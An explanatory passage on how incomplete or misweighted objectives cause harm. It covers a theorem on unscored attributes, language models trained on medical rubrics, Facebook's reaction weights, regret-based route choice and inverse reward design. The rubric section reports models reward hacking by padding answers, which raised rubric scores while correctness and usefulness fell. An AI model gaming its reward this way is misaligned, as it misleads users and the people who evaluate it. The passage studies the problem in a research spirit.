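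The other two faults lead to different choices when a shortcut opens with scores of (1.0, 0, 0.4). The agent with slightly wrong weights rates it 0.54 and stays on A. The agent without a safety weight takes the shortcut because it is a little quieter than A, and the owner's loss rises to 0.23. Any weight on safety, even one that is too small, gives an agent some reason to avoid danger. Safety scores can't fall below 0 here, so leaving out a weight of 0.5 can never cause a loss of more than 0.5, but many real harms have no such limit.

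### When a missing factor makes things arbitrarily bad

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete objective is certain to do serious damage. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each one. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so the attributes draw on a shared resource, and lowering one makes room to raise another. Each attribute has a minimum. The agent's objective covers only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world until that objective is as high as the constraint allows.

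If the world settles into a final state, every unscored attribute ends up at its minimum. If an unscored attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise a scored one. That would increase its objective, so the state would not be final. This happens even if the agent has no preference against the unscored attribute.

This may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. The main theorem therefore gives two conditions under which utility is certain to fall below any level we name. First, for every level of utility, the possible states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, so that states far enough away in any direction are either impossible or bad. Second, the minimum of an unscored attribute must be low enough. The result then holds for every incomplete objective that rises with the attributes it scores, and for any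 method of optimisation.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers score only revenue and engagement, leaving out diversity, which is about as hard to measure as engagement, and well-being, which is much harder. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and no value can go below zero. If it shifts resources evenly from the unscored pair to the scored pair, utility first rises from 16 to 20, at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state. A designer who checked the system at that point would conclude that the objective was working. Utility then falls to about 14.1, with 7.07 on each scored attribute and nothing on the others.

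Disaster isn't guaranteed if something limits the damage, as the floor at zero does in the example, or if trade-offs never become worse. If utility is speed plus safety and their sum can't exceed 10, an agent that scores only speed can trade away safety forever and utility stays at 10. Under some technical conditions on U and C, the theorem's sets are bounded if an attribute adds less and less utility per unit of resource as it grows. The proof also depends on the attributes sharing a resource. If a safer route is no slower, the agent gains nothing by choosing a more dangerous one.

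Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that some remedies work if we further assume that utility is concave and the constraint is convex. One is to make the agent hold every unscored attribute constant, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain. This is hard when the list of attributes is long and partly unknown, and it can rule out all progress. In the example, with diversity and well-being held at 7 and the other two attributes at (1, 1), raising one of those two requires lowering the other by at least as much.

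Another option is to let the person update the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this gives no benefit, because the agent might destroy much of an unscored attribute for a tiny gain before the next update, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If the agent wastes nothing, the person can do better by scoring the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of resource. In the example, sensitivity is 1/(2s), or 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two, so the designers initially chose the right attributes. Utility is then certain to rise for a while, as long as the agent changes the world only a little between updates.

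Combining the two remedies lets the agent reach the best state. At each update, the person scores the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the rest constant. But the person has to know how much they care about every attribute, including those they had trouble measuring.

### Trained models and incomplete rubrics

Language models trained on rubrics show both a missing-factor problem and a measurement problem, which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong language model grading the answers, and checked the grades against those of three frontier models.

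The weak grader was poor at judging whether answers met the criteria. For instance, it would accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. In the medical run, the three frontier models unanimously rejected 39% of the credit it newly gave early in training and 65% by the end, weighted by importance. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

Better grading did not supply the missing factors. When the frontier models compared medical answers using the rubric, they chose the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they chose the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9%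 went to checking correctness or avoiding faults. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong. The link between this imbalance and the worse answers is a correlation, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also blames the weighted sum. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its score on the kind of criteria it was trained on from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that prompt.

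The researchers could see the cause in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Mentioning an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changes it. When the scores are added together, a model can easily make up for the missing advice by mentioning extra items.

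They then tried several repairs.

| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Training-type criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, credit only if a whole group is met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

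Neither changing the weights nor shortening the answers had any effect. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, so the weighted sum was part of the problem. But every trained version still scored far below the untrained model and gave much longer answers. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation probably accounts for some of the remaining loss. A reader's attention is like the shared resource in the theorem, since every extra paragraph leaves less of it for the advice that matters, and nothing in the rubric protects it. The damage also depends on the subject, as the weighted sum lowered the corresponding scores less in science and dialogue than in medicine, and raised them in creative writing.

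Other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training. Dropping criteria at random may make a fixed list harder to exploit, but it can't add criteria missing from the list.

### Weights on clicks, likes and shares

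Social media platforms have used weighted sums to rank posts for billions of people. A typical system predicts how likely a user is to click on, like or share each post, and ranks the posts by the weighted sum of these predictions. These behaviours are imperfect proxies for what the user values, so the platform has a measurement problem whatever weights it chooses.

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, analysed how to set them. In their model, two producers compete for one user's attention, and the user is better off when the more valuable item comes first. Each behaviour has three properties:

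- *Value-faithfulness* is how much more the user engages in the behaviour with the better item than with the worse one.
- *Variance* is how noisy the platform's predictions of the behaviour are.
- *Strategy-robustness* is how costly it is for producers to drive up the behaviour without making a better item.

The chance of ranking the better item first depends on the expected gap between the two totals divided by the noise in that gap. The best weights for the user are therefore proportional to

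value-faithfulness / variance

Suppose likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01, and shares have 0.3 and 0.03. The ratios of value-faithfulness to variance are 20 and 10, so likes should get twice the weight of shares, even though shares have the higher value-faithfulness.

Producers respond to the weights by choosing how much effort to put into each behaviour, for example by writing a clickbait headline. Each maximises its chance of coming first minus the disutility of the effort. In equilibrium, both producers put the same effort into behaviour j, proportional to w_j divided by the behaviour's strategy-robustness, so the ranking is the same as if neither had tried. The user's best weights therefore don't depend on how easy a behaviour is to manipulate. But the producers' effort is wasted, and they would be better off if the platform put more weight on behaviours that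 are hard to manipulate.

The conclusion about users depends on the assumption that effort never changes an item's value. If producers make angrier posts to get comments, both items get worse and the user is worse off whichever item comes first.

Milli and colleagues tested the user's best weights on links that people shared on Facebook in 2017, using a data set of about 70 million links. They treated the "love" reaction as the sign of value and set the value-faithfulness of each other reaction to its correlation with "love". They used each month's data to choose the weights for ranking the next month's links. The resulting rankings gave users more value than Facebook's own weights did, and more than weights based on value-faithfulness alone. They also contained less misinformation and more links to high-quality sites, although the weights were not chosen for either purpose. The test reranked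 old links, so producers could not respond to the new rankings. Facebook's weights were also at a disadvantage when value was compared, because Facebook had not chosen them to predict "love".

### How Facebook weighted reactions

Facebook gave emoji reactions such as "love", "wow" and "angry" five times the weight of a like. According to Nieman Lab's (2021) account of leaked documents, the company reasoned that a reaction takes more effort and shows a stronger emotional response. One employee asked beforehand whether this would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

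In 2018 Facebook reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that a like counted for 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text for 5, and a significant comment or reshare for 30. These points were then multiplied according to how close the people were. Before multipliers, four significant comments outweighed 100 likes, and an insulting comment could presumably earn as many points as one that was part of a conversation.

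By Facebook's own measures, the change partly worked, slowing the decline in comments and mostly improving the number of daily users. But internal researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it brought in comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties and publishers have an interest in blaming the algorithm for their own choices, and Facebook replied that divisions in society had been growing for decades before the company existed. Still, the two-producer model predicts this response to weights, though it leaves out the harm to users.

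Facebook eventually set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on the site did not change. So the weight had increased harmful content without producing the engagement meant to justify it. The magazine Reason objects that "love" carried the same extra weight and that people clicked it far more often, 11 billion times a week against 429 million for "angry". But a rare reaction can still decide the order of the posts where it is concentrated, so these totals don't show that anger had little effect on ranking.

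Some of Facebook's other fixes failed because a post's total score could get so large. The company could halve the score of a post it thought was bad, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top of the feed anyway.

Platform employees usually set such weights by hand. According to Milli and colleagues, they rely on user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests, which compare versions of the system on different groups of users. Testing every combination of weights would be impractical. A/B tests are also bad at detecting changes in what producers make, because a publisher writes the same posts for both groups. Twitter published the weights of its ten behaviours in 2023, which lets outsiders examine them but also lets producers see what to aim for.

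### Choosing under uncertain weights

A designer who knows the weights are uncertain can have the agent take this into account when it chooses. The delivery agent's owner gave weights of (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) as importance ratings and (0.56, 0.33, 0.11) as swing weights. Suppose the designer considers the two sets equally plausible. A route's *regret* under a set of weights is the loss from choosing that route if those weights turn out to be the true ones.

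| Route | Total under ratings | Total under swing weights | Average total | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.530 | 0.659 | 0.595 | 0.140 |
| B | 0.670 | 0.553 | 0.612 | 0.106 |
| C | 0.580 | 0.600 | 0.590 | 0.090 |

**Averaging.** The agent can take the route with the highest average total, which is B. This method is simple, but the agent acts as if it were certain of the average weights, (0.48, 0.415, 0.105), however far apart the candidates are. The method also requires a probability for each candidate, and the agent would take A instead if the designer thought the swing weights were more than 57% likely to be right.

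**Minimising the worst regret** needs only a range for each weight. Here speed is between 0.40 and 0.56, safety between 0.33 and 0.50, and quiet between 0.10 and 0.11, with the weights adding up to 1. A route's regret is always highest at a corner of this region, so the designer only has to check the corners, which gives the worst regrets in the table. The agent takes route C, which can't be more than 0.090 worse than the best route.

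C is not the best route under any weights in the region, so the owner is certain to lose something in exchange for this protection. The choice also depends on routes the agent doesn't use. If roadworks close A, B's worst regret falls to 0.047 while C's stays at 0.090, so the agent switches from C to B. A designer who widens the ranges to be safe may also protect the owner against weights that nobody holds.

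Chen, Boggess and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, also use a range for each weight, but they leave more of the choice open. Their program works out the highest and lowest total on each factor among the policies that are best for some weights in the ranges. It then keeps as many actions as it can in each situation, as long as every policy built from them stays within those limits. For the delivery agent, this keeps A and B and drops C, so the agent has an alternative if one route is blocked. In an online study, 100 people found such sets of options more informative and satisfying than a single plan. But someone still has to choose between A and B, and the wrong choice can be up to 0.140 worse than the right one.

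If the agent could find out which weights were right, it would take B under the ratings and A under the swing weights, for an average total of 0.665. Without asking, it averages 0.612, so the answer is worth 0.053 per trip, about as much to this owner as saving two minutes. Asking whether the weight on quiet is 0.10 or 0.11 is worth nothing, because neither answer would change the route.

Asking takes the owner's time, and the answer may be wrong. If answers are wrong one time in five, the value of an answer falls to 0.028. If they are right less than 57% of the time, the agent does better to ignore them.

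### Reading written weights as evidence

These methods start from a set of plausible weights, which won't cover a factor that nobody thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for an agent to work out which of its weights to doubt. A designer usually writes weights with certain situations in mind and checks that they work there. The agent should therefore treat the weights as evidence about what the designer wants in those situations, and as little or no evidence about anything else.

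Let w be the true weights and φ̃ the factor totals that an agent earns in the designer's test situations when it follows the written weights. The method assumes that

P(written weights given w) ∝ e^(β·w·φ̃)

Designers are thus more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the test situations, and a larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w:

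P(w given the written weights) ∝ e^(β·w·φ̃) × P(w) / Z(w)

Z(w) adds up e^(β·w·φ̃) over all the weights the designer could have written. It takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to plan its behaviour for each of them.

Suppose the designer tested the swing weights on routes with no schools, and a school then opens on route A. The objective gives schools a weight of zero, but any other weight would have led to the same behaviour in the tests, so the zero is no evidence about the true weight. If the true weight on passing a school is equally likely to be 0 or −0.1, route A totals either 0.659 or 0.559, while C still totals 0.600. A's average is 0.609, so an agent that compares averages keeps taking A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent choose the option with the best worst case, which is C.

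This kind of caution requires measuring each option against a fixed reference point. Suppose the agent had none, and the designer had recorded the same fact the other way round, as a score of 1 for avoiding schools, with a weight of 0 or 0.1. Route A would then total 0.659 in both cases and C either 0.600 or 0.700, so the agent would take A. In the researchers' early comparison, the average factor totals from the test situations worked best as the reference point. With these, the agent takes route C whichever way the designer records schools.

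"Inverse Reward Design" tests the method on a simulated robot whose designer had planned for grass, dirt and a target, but not for lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through lava. The robot using inverse reward design drove through lava much less often, even when it had no lava sensor and the designer had fitted the reward to 50 raw measurements of the ground. It also did better when a measurement fault made two sensors that had always agreed in earlier tests disagree about lava. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted the ground into the three known types, because it could label lava as the target.

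An agent that avoids whatever its designer didn't foresee also misses good things. Suppose the new feature on route A is a cycle path, with a weight anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. The worst case for route A is again 0.559, so the agent takes route C and loses 0.159 if the path's weight is 0.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expect the real solution to involve asking the designer about the unfamiliar feature.

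The method also can't correct a designer's mistakes about the situations they did test. If test routes had included schools and the designer had carelessly accepted an agent that drove past them, the agent would count this as evidence that the owner doesn't mind.
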